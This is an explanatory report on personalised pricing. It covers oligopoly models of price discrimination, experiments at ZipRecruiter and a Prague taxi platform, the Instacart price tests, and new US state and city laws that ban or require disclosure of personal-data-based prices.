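Suppose two services stream the same concert, total demand at a price of p dollars is again 10 − p thousand, and captive and contested viewers have the same demand per person. If the services can tell the two groups apart, captive viewers pay the monopoly price of $5, and competition drives the price for contested viewers down to zero.

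If the services cannot tell captive viewers from contested ones, no fixed price is stable. Each service gains by slightly undercutting the other to win the contested viewers, but once prices are low enough, it earns more by giving up on them and charging its captive viewers $5. Both services therefore vary their prices unpredictably, much as shops hold irregular sales. With a quarter of viewers captive to each service, prices range from about $0.92 to $5.

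The table applies Tekdir's formulas to this concert, with surplus and profit in thousands of dollars.

| Captive to first / captive to second / contested (per cent) | Consumer surplus, not told apart | Consumer surplus, told apart | Profit, not told apart | Profit, told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 25 / 50 | 36.1 | 31.3 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 40 / 20 / 40 | 28.9 | 27.5 | 17.5 | 15.0 |
| 50 / 0 / 50 | 26.1 | 31.3 | 18.8 | 12.5 |

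A rule that stops services from charging captives more raises total consumer surplus in the first two markets but lowers it in the third. Under the rule, the only service with captives in the third market charges $5 half the time and leaves the contested viewers to its rival, which then has less reason to cut its price. Tekdir reports that Mark Armstrong and John Vickers found a general result of this kind in 2019. Charging captives more harms consumers when the sellers are nearly alike, but helps them when one seller has far more captives and demand is not too convex.

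Tekdir's own result covers every mix of captive and contested customers. For any given total profit, consumers do best when the sellers have equally many captives and cannot tell them from contested customers, and worst when the sellers can identify captives perfectly. This is because earning the same profit requires a higher average price when prices are more spread out. But a regulator choosing a rule cannot hold profit fixed. In the third market, profit falls by a third when sellers can tell customers apart, and consumers gain despite the wider spread of prices.

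In all three markets, the rule helps captive customers and hurts contested ones. A regulator may value this shift for its own sake if the captive customers are, for example, elderly people who find it hard to compare offers.

### Group pricing with several sellers

In *A sufficient statistics approach for welfare analysis of oligopolistic third-degree price discrimination*, Adachi extends the monopoly theory of group pricing to similar sellers that all serve the same two groups. Adachi gradually widens the gap allowed between the two groups' prices, as Aguirre and colleagues did for a monopolist.

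With competing sellers, the effect on welfare also depends on conduct, which is the share of customers lost to a small price rise by one seller who stop buying altogether rather than switch to a rival. Conduct is 1 for a monopolist and close to zero under intense competition. Under a technical condition on demand, group pricing raises total welfare if margin × conduct × pass-through is smaller in the high-price group than in the low-price group, with all three measured at the separate prices. When competition for the low-price group is already intense, its price is near cost, so a further cut adds little to welfare and discrimination is more likely to reduce total welfare.

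The test for consumer surplus does not include a term for how sellers compete, because the effect of a small price change on consumers does not depend on where departing customers go. A slight cap on the price gap therefore helps consumers under the same condition as with a monopolist, namely if margin × pass-through is larger in the high-price group. Adachi needs a stronger condition to extend this result to the whole move from separate prices to a uniform price, and straight-line demand never meets it.

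The test looks the same when sellers compete, but its inputs change. Competition lowers margins but tends to raise pass-through. In Adachi's example with two sellers and linear demand, pass-through rises from one half towards 1 as the sellers' products become closer substitutes.

Adachi's sellers also agree on which group should pay more. The shops on the road disagree, because each wants to charge more to its own neighbours, who are the people its rival offers a discount. Adachi cites a 1998 result by Kenneth Corts that charging groups separately can lower the price for every group only when sellers disagree in this way.

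### How a limit can soften competition

A shop that must charge everyone the same price cannot match a rival's offer to one customer without cutting its price for all the others, so it matches fewer offers. Thisse and Vives, whom Armstrong quotes, wrote that banning selective price cuts gives a competitor "some protection against price attacks".

A retailer with branches in two towns shows the effect. In the first town, it has no competitor, and demand is (10 − p) thousand. In the second, it competes with a local shop for 16,000 customers who live along a road like the one above, except that t is $4. The product again costs nothing to make. Surplus and profit are in thousands of dollars.

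| Limit on the retailer | Retailer's price, first / second town | Local shop's price | Change in surplus, first town | Change in surplus, second town | Retailer's profit | Local shop's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 / 4 | 4 | – | – | 57.0 | 32.0 |
| Prices at most 50 cents apart | 4.70 / 4.20 | 4.10 | +1.5 | −2.4 | 57.7 | 33.6 |
| One price | 4.40 / 4.40 | 4.20 | +3.2 | −4.8 | 58.1 | 35.3 |

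The cap helps customers in the town without competition, but customers in the other town lose more. The local shop raises its price even though the rule does not apply to it, because its rival now competes less aggressively. The retailer also earns more, which a monopolist never could under such a rule.

The result reverses if customers in the second town see the two shops as closer substitutes. With t at $2, the retailer would charge $5 in the first town and $2 in the second without a rule, and $2.75 in both if it had to charge one price. Under the single price, customers in the first town would gain about $13,800 and those in the second would lose about $8,700, so consumers as a whole would gain. Comparing margin × pass-through across the towns gives the right answer in both cases. It is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 in the first town. In the second, it is 4 × 1 = 4 when t is $4 and 2 × 1 = 2 when t is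 $2.

A limit also has to define which price must be equal. On the road, customers pay for their own travel, so distant customers pay more in total even when the price at the shop door is uniform. *Spatial price policies reconsidered*, a 1989 article that adds differences in taste to the model, ranks consumer surplus highest when everyone pays the same price including delivery, lowest when everyone pays the same price at the shop door, and in between when prices vary by location. Profits follow the opposite order.

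### Entry, collusion and search

These comparisons hold the number of sellers fixed, but if personalised pricing lowers profits, some sellers may leave or never enter. Norman and Thisse's *Product Variety and Welfare under Discriminatory and Mill Pricing Policies* finds that personalised pricing can deter entry and leave consumers with fewer varieties, even though it makes existing sellers compete harder. Rhodes and Zhou reach a more favourable result for cases in which existing sellers do not change their products when a newcomer enters. In those cases, a newcomer's profit under personalised pricing equals what it adds to total welfare, so the efficient number of sellers enters. Consumers are then better off than under uniform prices, apart from complications that arise because the number of sellers must be a whole number.

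The models also assume that sellers set prices independently. Armstrong describes how a promise to match any rival's lower price can undermine this assumption. If all customers know every price and can easily prove it, a seller that undercuts its rival gains no customers, so neither has a reason to cut its price. Such a promise is a form of price discrimination, because only customers who bring evidence of a lower price pay less. When finding that evidence takes effort, the promise may instead serve as a discount for people with time to search, and consumers can sometimes benefit.

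Finally, customers in these models either see every offer made to them without effort or never look beyond one seller. Real customers decide how much to search, and personalised prices may make them search more or less. A loyal customer who faces a high price has more reason to look elsewhere, but customers can infer less about what they would be charged from a price that a neighbour paid or a website advertised.

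## What have pricing experiments and market data shown?

The effect of personalised prices on consumers depends on the shape of demand, so a few economists have worked with companies to measure it. In the most detailed study, Dubé and Misra tested random and then personalised prices at ZipRecruiter in 2015. They studied small employers, typically with fewer than 50 staff, looking to fill one to three jobs. ZipRecruiter charged them $99 a month when the study began.

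### The ZipRecruiter experiments

In the first experiment, 7,867 new employers reached the payment page, and each saw one of ten prices, assigned at random, from $19 to $399. Raising the price from $99 to $199 reduced the share who subscribed from 24 to 18 per cent, a loss of only a quarter of the buyers. Because serving one more employer cost almost nothing, this means $99 was far below the most profitable price.

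Each employer had already answered questions about itself and the job, such as which state it was in and whether it offered medical benefits. Dubé and Misra turned 12 of these answers into 133 yes-or-no variables, then estimated how each variable affected an employer's chance of subscribing and its sensitivity to price. With so many variables, some can easily seem to matter just by chance, so they used the LASSO, a method that drops variables that predict little. The table shows the model's predictions, averaged over everyone who sees a price, including those who don't subscribe.

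| Pricing | Monthly price | Share who subscribe | Revenue | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best uniform price | $327 | 12% | $39.01 | $95.22 |
| Personalised | $126 to $6,292 | 12% | $46.57 | $71.41 |
| Personalised, at most $499 | $126 to $499 | 13% | $42.21 | $93.28 |

Compared with the best uniform price, personalised prices raise expected revenue by 19 per cent and lower consumer surplus by 25 per cent (23 per cent in the 2021 working paper). On average, each consumer loses about $24 and the seller gains less than $8, so total welfare also falls.

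The second experiment, in October and November 2015, tested these predictions on about 5,300 new small employers. ZipRecruiter charged about a quarter $99, another quarter $249 and the rest a personalised price of at most $499. Average revenue was $22.57 at the $99 price, $37.79 at $249 and $41.59 with personalised prices, close to the predicted $25.50, $38.37 and $41.05. Personalised prices earned 10 per cent more than the $249 price, but the difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

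The second experiment supports the revenue figures, but it can't confirm the figures for consumer surplus, because surplus can't be observed directly. Those figures depend on the demand model, which is least reliable at very high prices. About a quarter of the personalised prices were above $399, the highest price in the first experiment, and the second experiment tested no price above $499. The estimated loss of 25 per cent therefore rests partly on guesses about how many employers would pay untested prices.

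### How can most customers gain while consumers as a whole lose?

About 63 per cent of employers would pay less under personalised pricing than under the best uniform price of $327. The median personalised price is $277, which is $50 lower. But an employer charged $1,000 would pay $673 more if it still subscribed, more than 13 times that $50 saving. Large increases for a minority of employers can therefore outweigh the savings for the majority.

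This also explains why a price cap of $499 makes such a large difference. It costs the seller about $4 in revenue per prospective customer but gives consumers about $22. With the cap, personalised pricing lowers consumer surplus by only 2 per cent compared with the best uniform price, and still raises revenue by 8 per cent. ZipRecruiter's managers chose the cap themselves because they feared that higher prices would damage customers' goodwill.

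Small companies and those hiring part-time staff were more likely to get a lower price, while larger companies offering full-time jobs with benefits were more likely to pay more. Someone who particularly cares about small employers might accept a lower total in return for this redistribution.

Dubé and Misra therefore also calculate averages that give more weight to customers with little surplus. Suppose a price change raises one customer's surplus from $10 to $20 and lowers another's from $100 to $80. The ordinary average falls from $55 to $50. The geometric mean, which here is the square root of the two amounts multiplied together, rises from $32 to $40. The harmonic mean, which gives the smaller amount even more weight, rises from $18 to $32.

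All three averages come from one formula, which raises each customer's surplus to the power r, takes the ordinary average, and raises the result to the power 1/r. Setting r to 1 gives the ordinary average and −1 gives the harmonic mean, while the geometric mean is the limit as r approaches zero. At ZipRecruiter, personalised prices without a maximum lower the ordinary average by 25 per cent but raise the geometric mean by 1 per cent and the harmonic mean by 39 per cent. Personalised prices raise the average only if r is below about 0.06, so preferring them requires a fairly strong aversion to inequality.

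These averages compare employers' gains from one service, not their wealth. An employer may have a small surplus because it has little money or because it hardly needs ZipRecruiter, and the formula does not distinguish between these cases.

The estimated loss to consumers also depends on the baseline. According to the working paper, personalised prices would lower consumer surplus by 47 per cent compared with the original price of $99. Together with the 23 per cent fall from the best uniform price, this implies that raising the price from $99 to that uniform price would already lower consumer surplus by about 31 per cent. Most of the loss would therefore come from a price increase for everyone, which a ban on personalised pricing would not prevent. ZipRecruiter raised its standard price to $249 soon after the first experiment.

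### Would less data have helped?

Dubé and Misra also simulated ZipRecruiter setting prices with only some of its data. They sorted the features into six groups, such as the employer's state, the job category and the benefits on offer, and tried 62 combinations. Every combination left consumers worse off than the best uniform price. The least harmful one used only the type of employment and the number of jobs to fill, and left consumers with 87 per cent of their surplus under uniform pricing. Using all the data left them with 75 per cent, and the worst combinations left them with about 70 per cent.

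Taking data away from the seller therefore sometimes hurt consumers. For example, prices based only on benefits left consumers almost $1 worse off than prices that also depended on the type of company and the number of jobs. Other restrictions, such as forbidding the use of job category or state, helped consumers.

An example from the study shows how extra data can help consumers. Six customers would pay up to $1, $2, $3, $4, $5 and $6, and serving each has a tiny cost. The most profitable uniform price is $4, which gives consumers a surplus of $3. If the seller can identify only the $1 customer, it charges that person $1 and everyone else $4, and consumer surplus stays at $3. If it can also separate the $2 and $3 customers from the rest, it charges those two $2. Nobody pays more than before, and consumer surplus rises to $4. A rule that stopped the seller from telling these two customers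 apart from the last three would have priced the two of them out.

Using more of the ZipRecruiter data does not always leave consumers worse off (the data are not "monotonically bad", in the terms of Farboodi and colleagues), so a partial ban could help or harm consumers depending on which features it covers. However, consumer surplus differs little between similar combinations of features, often by about 1 per cent. It differs much more between using any of these data and using none.

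### Ride-hailing in Prague

A second study finds a much smaller loss for consumers. Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* summarises work by Nicholas Buchholz and four co-authors on Liftago, a taxi platform in Prague. When a rider requests a trip, nearby drivers bid a price and a waiting time, and the rider picks one offer or none. The data cover 1.9 million requests by 114,000 riders between 2016 and 2018. Because the same riders appear many times, the researchers could estimate how each one weighs price against waiting.

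The researchers used their estimates to simulate what would happen if the Liftago platform set fares itself, first without and then with data about individual riders. Liftago did not personalise its prices.

| Change in the simulation | Platform's profit | Drivers' profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| From driver bids to fares set without rider data | Nearly triples | −75% | About −33% |
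| From those fares to personalised fares | +8% | +13% | −2 to −3% |

As at ZipRecruiter, the general price increase costs consumers much more than personalisation does. Personalised fares leave 62.5 per cent of riders better off. Surplus nearly triples for riders who care most about both price and waiting time, but falls by about half for those who care least about either. Average fares are slightly lower than under uniform pricing and more people complete a trip, so total welfare rises by about 5 per cent, whereas it fell at ZipRecruiter.

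The platform could get part of this benefit without using personal data, through second-degree price discrimination. If it charged everyone more for a quick pickup and less for a slow one, its profit would rise by up to 0.9 per cent and consumers would do slightly better than under uniform pricing.

The simulation assumes that drivers stay even though their income falls sharply when the platform starts setting fares. Microeconomic Insights describes this as reasonable for a small platform in the short run, but less so for a large one. If drivers left, waiting times would probably rise and riders would lose more than the table shows.

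### From one discount to many

Personalised pricing often takes the form of discounts, which customers may resent less than a higher price. Zhang and Misra (2026), in *Coarse Personalization*, study how many different discounts a food delivery company should offer. The company had given 1.2 million US customers either no discount or one chosen at random from eight, ranging from 2 to 5 dollars or from 5 to 20 per cent. Zhang and Misra estimated how each customer responds, then calculated the most profitable set of one to ten offers and which customers should get each offer.

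The table shows changes from the best single offer, which gives everyone about $1.69 off. Amounts are in thousands of dollars, and profit is after subtracting the $1,000 cost of running each offer.

| Number of different offers | Consumer surplus | Company's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −14.7 | +19.5 | +4.8 |
| 3 | −13.0 | +22.8 | +9.7 |
| 4 | −31.4 | +23.5 | −7.9 |
| 5 | −30.8 | +24.1 | −6.6 |
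| 7 | −30.3 | +23.5 | −6.8 |
| 10 | −33.2 | +21.3 | −11.9 |

Consumer surplus is highest when everybody gets the same discount. It falls unevenly as the number of different offers increases, dropping by about $18,000 between three offers and four, then rising by about $1,000 between four and seven. The company's profit peaks at five offers and total welfare peaks at three, so the company can choose a number of offers that is bad for consumers and not the best for total welfare.

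All these amounts are small. A loss of $33,000 is less than 3 cents per customer, or roughly 1.6 per cent of the value of the single discount. The estimates also depend on strong assumptions. Zhang and Misra count a discount's face value as the customer's gain, and they estimate responses to discounts that the company never tested. With ten offers, about 93 per cent of customers would get between $1 and $2 off, although the smallest dollar discount in the experiment was $2.

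### Do people change their answers when these set the price?

Dubé and Misra assume that employers describe themselves truthfully. That is plausible at ZipRecruiter because it uses the same answers to find suitable applicants, so an employer that lied to get a lower price would get worse matches. Customers in other markets may have less to lose by lying.

Bó, Chen and Hakimov (2024), in *Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy*, tested this by selling lottery tickets with a 50 per cent chance of winning £5. They first asked 804 people in the United States about their attitudes to risk, their taste in films and how much they would pay for a ticket. These people had no reason to misreport, because they received a fixed payment and their answers did not affect any price. The researchers used the answers to build two pricing models, one based on attitudes to risk and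 one on film ratings.

About 300 new participants then took each survey, knowing that their answers would determine their price. The models set the price at £1.09, £1.85 or £2.09. Participants could pay 10 pence to hide their answers before seeing their price and get the standard price of £1.85 instead.

| | Risk survey | Film survey |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with signs of manipulation | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
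| Predicted willingness to pay, compared with truthful answers | About 8 pence lower | No significant difference |
| Participants who paid to hide their answers | 31% | 23% |
| Of those who did not hide them, share who were right not to | 67% | 24% |

In the risk survey, participants could guess that someone who avoids risk would pay less for a lottery ticket, and many answered accordingly. Film ratings have a much less obvious link to lottery tickets, but they predicted willingness to pay almost as well as the survey did, perhaps because both reflect personality and gender. Participants seem to have assumed that their taste in films would hardly matter. About three quarters of those who left their film ratings visible were charged the highest price and would have saved money by paying to hide them.

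The announcement that a lottery ticket would be for sale might itself have changed people's answers. Bó and colleagues therefore ran another version in which participants knew the price was fixed in advance. Compared with this group, participants whose answers set the price still showed signs of manipulating their answers to four of the ten risk questions, but to none of the film questions.

The experiment covers one cheap, unusual product, and participants had no chance to learn from repeated purchases. It still suggests that people can defend themselves much better against obvious uses of their data than against obscure ones. Just telling customers that an algorithm uses their data may not help much if they cannot tell which data matter.

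### What do sellers do in practice?

Evidence of actual personalised pricing is patchy, because outsiders rarely see how a seller sets its prices. Bó and colleagues cite European consumer reports that airlines charged more to people using Mac computers or phones. They also cite a finding by the Dutch consumer authority that the shopping platform Wish set prices in the European Union according to location. Elmachtoub and colleagues describe US lawmakers' fears that Delta Air Lines would use artificial intelligence to push each fare up to the passenger's "pain point". Delta told the lawmakers in 2025 that it would not personalise fares in this way.

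In January 2025, FTC staff published initial findings from an inquiry into companies that supply pricing tools. The staff found that these tools could use details as specific as a shopper's location, browsing history and mouse movements, and that the suppliers had at least 250 clients. To protect business secrets, the staff used hypothetical examples of how prices might vary. The findings therefore show that sellers can buy these tools, but not how much prices differ between customers or who pays more.

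The best-known recent case is Instacart, a US grocery delivery company. For its report *Same Cart, Different Price* (2025), the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative worked with Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union to recruit 437 shoppers in four cities. The shoppers put the same items from the same shop into their online carts at the same time. Nearly three quarters of the items appeared at more than one price, according to Fortune (2025). 6abc's *Instacart responds to new report on grocery store price experiments* (2025) reported that the same box of crackers at a Seattle shop cost some shoppers $3.99 and others $4.89.

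Because everyone shopped at the same moment, changes in market conditions cannot explain these differences. But random price tests would produce the same pattern, so the comparison does not show that Instacart used personal data. Fortune reported that the programme was meant to help retailers learn what customers would pay. ZipRecruiter's first experiment had the same purpose. To find out whether personal data affected the prices, researchers would have to compare the prices with shoppers' characteristics, or use identical accounts as the Northeastern University researchers did.

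Suppose a shop that would otherwise charge everyone $4.44 for the crackers shows $3.99 to half its customers, chosen at random, and $4.89 to the rest. The average price offered stays the same, so total consumer surplus can't fall, because customers can buy more at the low price and less at the high one. Personalised prices can reduce total consumer surplus, because the seller aims the higher price at people who are unlikely to stop buying.

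Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025) estimates that the tests could cost a family up to $1,200 a year. If the prices were random, this figure is better read as the extra amount an unlucky household might pay than as an average loss, since other households would have paid less. Random tests may still be unfair to shoppers who believe everyone pays the same, and retailers can use the results to set personalised prices later. Instacart ended the tests on 22 December 2025, two weeks after the report came out.

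### What can prices and sales alone reveal?

Regulators can rarely run an experiment like ZipRecruiter's. *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare*, by João Thereze and Udayan Vaidya, shows how to judge some cases from prices and sales alone, if demand stays the same and the seller chooses its most profitable prices.

Suppose a seller with no costs charges everyone $10 and has 1,000 buyers. It then divides its customers into two segments and sells to 700 people at $8 and 400 at $12. This is a scaled-up version of an example in the paper. The smallest possible gain for consumers can be calculated in four steps.

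1. The high-price segment brings in 12 × 400 = $4,800. If more than 480 people in it had been willing to pay $10, the seller would have earned more by charging them $10. At most 480 of the original buyers were therefore in this segment.
2. At least 520 of the original buyers were in the other segment. Each of them saves $2, so that segment gains at least $1,040.
3. By the same reasoning, at most 4,800/p people in the high-price segment would buy at any price p between $10 and $12. Adding up the loss as the price rises from $10 to $12 gives at most 4,800 × ln(1.2), or about $875.
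4. Consumers as a whole therefore gain at least 1,040 − 875 = $165.

A similar calculation shows that consumers gain at most about $450. The regulator can be sure that they gained, even though it knows nothing else about the demand curves.

Suppose instead that the higher price is $24 rather than $12, again with 400 buyers. Anyone who buys at $24 would also have bought at $10, so these 400 people each pay $14 more, and their segment loses at least $5,600. The other segment gains at most 8 × 700 × ln(10/8), or about $1,250. Consumers as a whole therefore lose at least $4,350. Total sales still rise from 1,000 to 1,100, so a regulator who looked only at sales would miss the loss.

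Researchers can also check the method's assumptions. For each new price, they count everyone who later paid at least that much. If the seller could have earned more than its original revenue by charging all of them that price from the start, the original price was not the most profitable one, or demand has changed. For example, if 600 people rather than 400 had bought at $12, then 1,300 people would have been willing to pay at least $8. Charging all of them $8 would have earned $10,400, more than the original $10,000. The seller's total revenue must also be at least as high as it was before the change. Thereze and Vaidya show that data passing these checks are always consistent with price discrimination.

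Many real cases would not meet the assumptions. ZipRecruiter's original price of $99 was far from the most profitable one, and a seller testing random prices is not yet trying to maximise profit from each customer. Even when the data meet the assumptions, the range of possible effects may include both gains and losses. The method is therefore best for a first screening, after which a regulator could study the unclear cases in more detail.

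### How far do these results carry over?

The studies at ZipRecruiter and Liftago both found that most customers would pay less under personalised pricing, but that consumers as a whole would be somewhat worse off. Two platforms are too few to support a general rule. ZipRecruiter's customers were businesses that could not easily find out what others paid, and its managers expected no reaction from competitors. In other markets, shoppers who discover that a neighbour pays less may buy elsewhere, and rivals may undercut the high prices, as they do in the models of competition.

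Better data could also leave consumers worse off. Even with all its features, ZipRecruiter's personalised pricing would have earned only 30 per cent as much as perfect price discrimination. The company used only answers that employers knowingly gave when they registered. A seller that also tracked customers' behaviour over time might take more of the remaining surplus.

For a similarity constraint, the main gap in this evidence is that the studies mostly compare personalised prices with a uniform price. Still, ZipRecruiter's demand model gives a hint about what a mild limit would do. The model assumes that demand is logistic. With no costs, the most profitable price is then

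1 / (β × share who do not buy),

where β is the proportion by which the odds of a purchase fall for each extra dollar. Pass-through equals the share who do not buy. The margin multiplied by pass-through is therefore simply 1/β.

The test for a slight cap compares this product across the two groups, so here a slight cap helps consumers if the high-price group is less sensitive to price. Suppose half of each group would subscribe if the service were free, and price sensitivity, β, is 0.004 in one group and 0.008 in the other. The seller charges them about $320 and $160. The products are 250 and 125, so a slight cap helps consumers. If the groups had the same β and differed only in how many would subscribe for free, a slight cap would barely change total consumer surplus.

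ZipRecruiter's personalised prices in the thousands of dollars were almost certainly for employers whose estimated price sensitivity was close to zero. If the logistic model is right, a mild limit on price gaps would therefore probably have raised consumer surplus. The maximum price of $499 is further evidence for this, but it is a different kind of rule because it can only stop the seller from charging some employers more. A cap on price gaps also gives the seller a reason to raise the $126 price that the most price-sensitive employers would pay.

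## What do laws against personalised prices forbid, and what have price limits done?

Most of the recent US laws on personalised pricing forbid sellers from using personal data to set prices, and the others only require sellers to tell customers about it. They do not cap the gap between two customers' prices. The table shows the laws as of 5 December 2026.

| Law or proposal | Status | What it covers | Kind of limit |
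|---|---|---|---|
| New York State, disclosure act | In force since 10 November 2025 | Most goods and services | Disclosure |
| Maryland | In force since 1 October 2026 | Untaxed food from large shops and delivery services | Ban on using personal data |
| Connecticut | Starts on 1 July 2027 | Retailers and delivery services; other online sellers | Ban for the former, disclosure for the latter |
| New Jersey | Starts on 1 August 2027 | Groceries and household goods | Ban on using personal data |
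| New York City | Passed on 12 November 2026, awaiting the mayor's signature | Most goods and services | Ban on using personal data |
| New York State, One Fair Price Act | Passed on 4 June 2026, awaiting the governor's decision | Most consumer goods and services | Ban on using personal data |
| FTC, draft policy statement | Comments closed on 25 September 2026 | Goods that customers expect to cost everyone the same | Disclosure |

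The terms for Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey come from *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, a survey of state laws by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Seattle enacted a ban in October 2026. In *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, Smalley (2026) describes it as similar to New York City's. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, has until 31 December to act on the state bill, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. On 1 December, a business group was still urging her to veto it (Bolt, 2026, *NYS Surveillance Pricing bill could limit discounts; Business Council urges veto*).

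### What must sellers disclose?

Under New York's disclosure act, a seller that advertises a price set by an algorithm using a customer's personal data must display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The act exempts insurers, many financial institutions and ride fares that depend only on the length of the trip. If a seller ignores a warning letter from the attorney general, a court can fine it up to $1,000 per violation. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), the official text of the One Fair Price Act, includes these terms as the existing law it would replace.

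The New York notice does not show which data the seller used, or whether the data raised or lowered the price. Connecticut's notice for online sellers reads "This price was increased using your personal data". Sellers do not have to display it when the price is discounted.

Under the FTC's draft statement, sellers should disclose more. If customers reasonably expect everyone to pay the same price, the seller should disclose that the price is personal, what it is based on and what types of data were used to set it. Calling a price "specially selected" would probably be misleading. A seller could instead explain that it estimated the customer's willingness to pay from earlier purchases through the same account. The statement would have no legal force of its own, as Truth on the Market's *Fine Print for Every Price* (2026) points out, so in any lawsuit the FTC would still have to prove that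 the seller broke an existing law.

In the lottery ticket experiment, people defended themselves much better when they could guess which answers affected the price, which is a reason to prefer the FTC's longer notice to New York's. But a notice helps customers only if they have a better option. The FTC suggests private browsing or a different retailer. Suppose the seller in example A, where adults pay $5 and students $3, lets anyone hide their data. It can charge anonymous visitors $5 and offer $3 to those who identify themselves as students. Adults who hide their data then still pay $5, unless a rival charges less or so many students also hide that the seller has to cut the anonymous price.

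### What do the bans cover?

Maryland's law bars food shops of at least 15,000 square feet and food delivery services from using personal data to charge a specific consumer more for food that is exempt from sales tax. The law calls this "dynamic pricing", a term that usually means prices that follow market conditions. Legislators dropped earlier wording that also covered groups of consumers, which may leave a large gap. A feature-based pricing system sets a price for each segment, so a shop could argue that a higher price for everyone who recently bought baby food is not specific to any one of them. Connecticut and New Jersey cover groups as well as individuals.

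Maryland also limits the use of data that reveal, directly or by implication, a characteristic such as race or sex. A shop may not use such data to deny a customer an advantage that others get. This is the closest any of these state laws comes to a group parity rule, but it does not require equal average prices across groups.

New Jersey's ban covers food, cleaning products, health and beauty products and pet supplies. The state has also barred new electronic shelf labels for one year from February 2027, while officials study whether the labels make personalised pricing easier.

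The One Fair Price Act is much broader. It would bar sellers from letting an algorithm vary a product's price between customers based on their personal data, even if the algorithm sets only part of the price. Sellers also could not advertise such prices, or collect and share personal data to set them. The New York City bill uses the same basic definition, according to *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026) on intro.nyc, a site that tracks the council's legislation. The council passed the bill 44 to 5.

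Even this broad ban allows some price differences. A chain can charge different prices in different shops, and an online shop can change its prices every hour. A purely random price test also seems lawful, because it does not depend on who the customer is. The state bill covers only people who buy for personal, family or household use, so it would not have protected the employers in the ZipRecruiter experiments.

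Price differences that reflect cost usually help consumers, and the laws of Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey allow at least some of them. The New York City bill, as introduced, did too, according to the NYC Food Policy Center's *New York Takes On Surveillance and Dynamic Pricing*. The New York State bill has no general exemption for costs, but it exempts insurers and prices based on creditworthiness, and it lets a company use a location that the customer has knowingly shared to work out mileage costs or local demand.

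New York City could fine a seller up to $1,000 per violation. Under the state bill, the maximum would be $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one, and a court could also order refunds. In Maryland, a seller gets 45 days to correct a violation before the state can act.

Whether fines deter sellers depends on how many violations come to light. If personalising a price earns a shop an extra $1 per sale, a $1,000 fine makes it unprofitable only if the city punishes at least one violation in a thousand. That may be hard, because outsiders can't easily spot violations. New York's legislators removed a provision that would have let customers sue, which leaves enforcement to the attorney general. The American Economic Liberties Project, a group that campaigns against monopolies, asks the governor to restore it in *NY’s Surveillance Pricing Bill Is a Step in the Right Direction*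 (2026). New Jersey's law may allow customers to claim three times their losses under the state's Consumer Fraud Act.

### Why do exemptions for discounts matter?

The three state laws and both New York bills exempt certain discounts and loyalty schemes. These exemptions can undo much of a ban's effect, because a seller can still charge individual prices by setting a high list price and giving individual discounts. If the seller in example A lists the concert at $5 and gives students $2 off, everyone pays what they would have paid without a ban.

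A rule against *raising* a price with personal data has the same weakness. The seller in example A has raised the adult price and lowered the student price compared with the uniform price of $4, but has only given a discount compared with the list price of $5. Maryland forbids only higher prices and Connecticut's notice applies only to increases, so what these laws cover depends heavily on which price the authorities take as the starting point.

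The next table compares three rules in example A, where the second group is students, and example B, where it is schoolchildren. The middle row assumes the seller may offer a discount only to first-time customers, who make up 80 per cent of the second group and 20 per cent of adults. Consumer surplus is in thousands of dollars.

| Rule | A: list / discounted price | A: consumer surplus | B: list / discounted price | B: consumer surplus |
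|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban, or a ban that exempts discounts for the second group | 5 / 3 | 17 | 5 / 2 | 14.5 |
| Ban that exempts only discounts for first-time customers | 4.60 / 3.40 | 18.9 | 5 / 2.60 | 16.3 |
| Ban without exemptions | 4 | 20 | 5 | 12.5 |

In example A, consumers gain most from a ban with no exemptions. Exempting first-time discounts lets the seller roughly separate students from adults, which removes about a third of the gain from a complete ban. In example B, the same exemption makes consumers better off. Under a complete ban, the seller would charge $5 and sell nothing to children. With the exemption, the list price is still $5, so nobody pays more, and new customers, both children and adults, pay $2.60. Consumers also do better than they would with separate prices for adults and children, because some adults get the discount too.

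#### Which discounts would New York allow?

The One Fair Price Act limits the grounds on which a shop can give a discount to some customers and not to others. The main ones are:

- membership of a loyalty scheme, if all members in the area get the same offer, or if the scheme has published tiers based on past purchases;
- membership of a broad class, such as seniors, veterans or teachers, if customers volunteer this themselves;
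- past purchases from the same shop, including returns, if the shop does not combine them with other data.

The shop must disclose the conditions and give the discount to everyone who meets them. It must also measure the discount from a price it has offered to the public for a reasonably long and recent period.

That last condition stops a shop from inventing a list price that nobody pays. It would not stop the seller in example A, because half of all adults buy at $5. The limits on data probably matter more, because a shop without browsing history, device data and estimates of income has to sort its customers much more coarsely. Published conditions also make it harder for the seller to keep its groups apart, because customers can qualify on purpose, for example by opening a second account to get a discount for newcomers.

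The same exemption can also let shops charge less to customers who cost less to serve. A shop could not charge more to people who send back half of what they order, but it could offer a discount to those who rarely return anything.

### Would shoppers lose their discounts?

Most of the industry's objections concern discounts. In a leaflet, the Business Council of New York State (2026), which represents employers, argues that the bill would make it illegal for a shop to offer 10 per cent off to a shopper who left an item in an online cart a week earlier. Clark (2026) reports in *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing* that the council launched a six-figure campaign against the state and city bills in November. The office of Attorney General Letitia James, which helped to write the state bill, disputes the council's reading. In a statement published by the New York State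 Senate (2026), the bill's sponsor also says that common discounts would remain legal as long as sellers offer them fairly and disclose the conditions.

The Business Council seems to be largely right about the abandoned cart. Its leaflet is about an earlier version of the bill, but the version that passed still does not list browsing history among the permitted grounds for a discount. A shop could not reserve the 10 per cent discount for people who had left something in their cart, but it could send them a code that anyone may use, because the bill lets shops advertise generally available discounts to win back customers.

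This may be a bigger loophole than either side suggests. A shop could use personal data to choose whom to tell about a public discount code. Everyone else would mostly go on paying the list price, so the shop could end up charging much the same prices as before. How far it could go depends on what the attorney general and the courts accept as "generally available".

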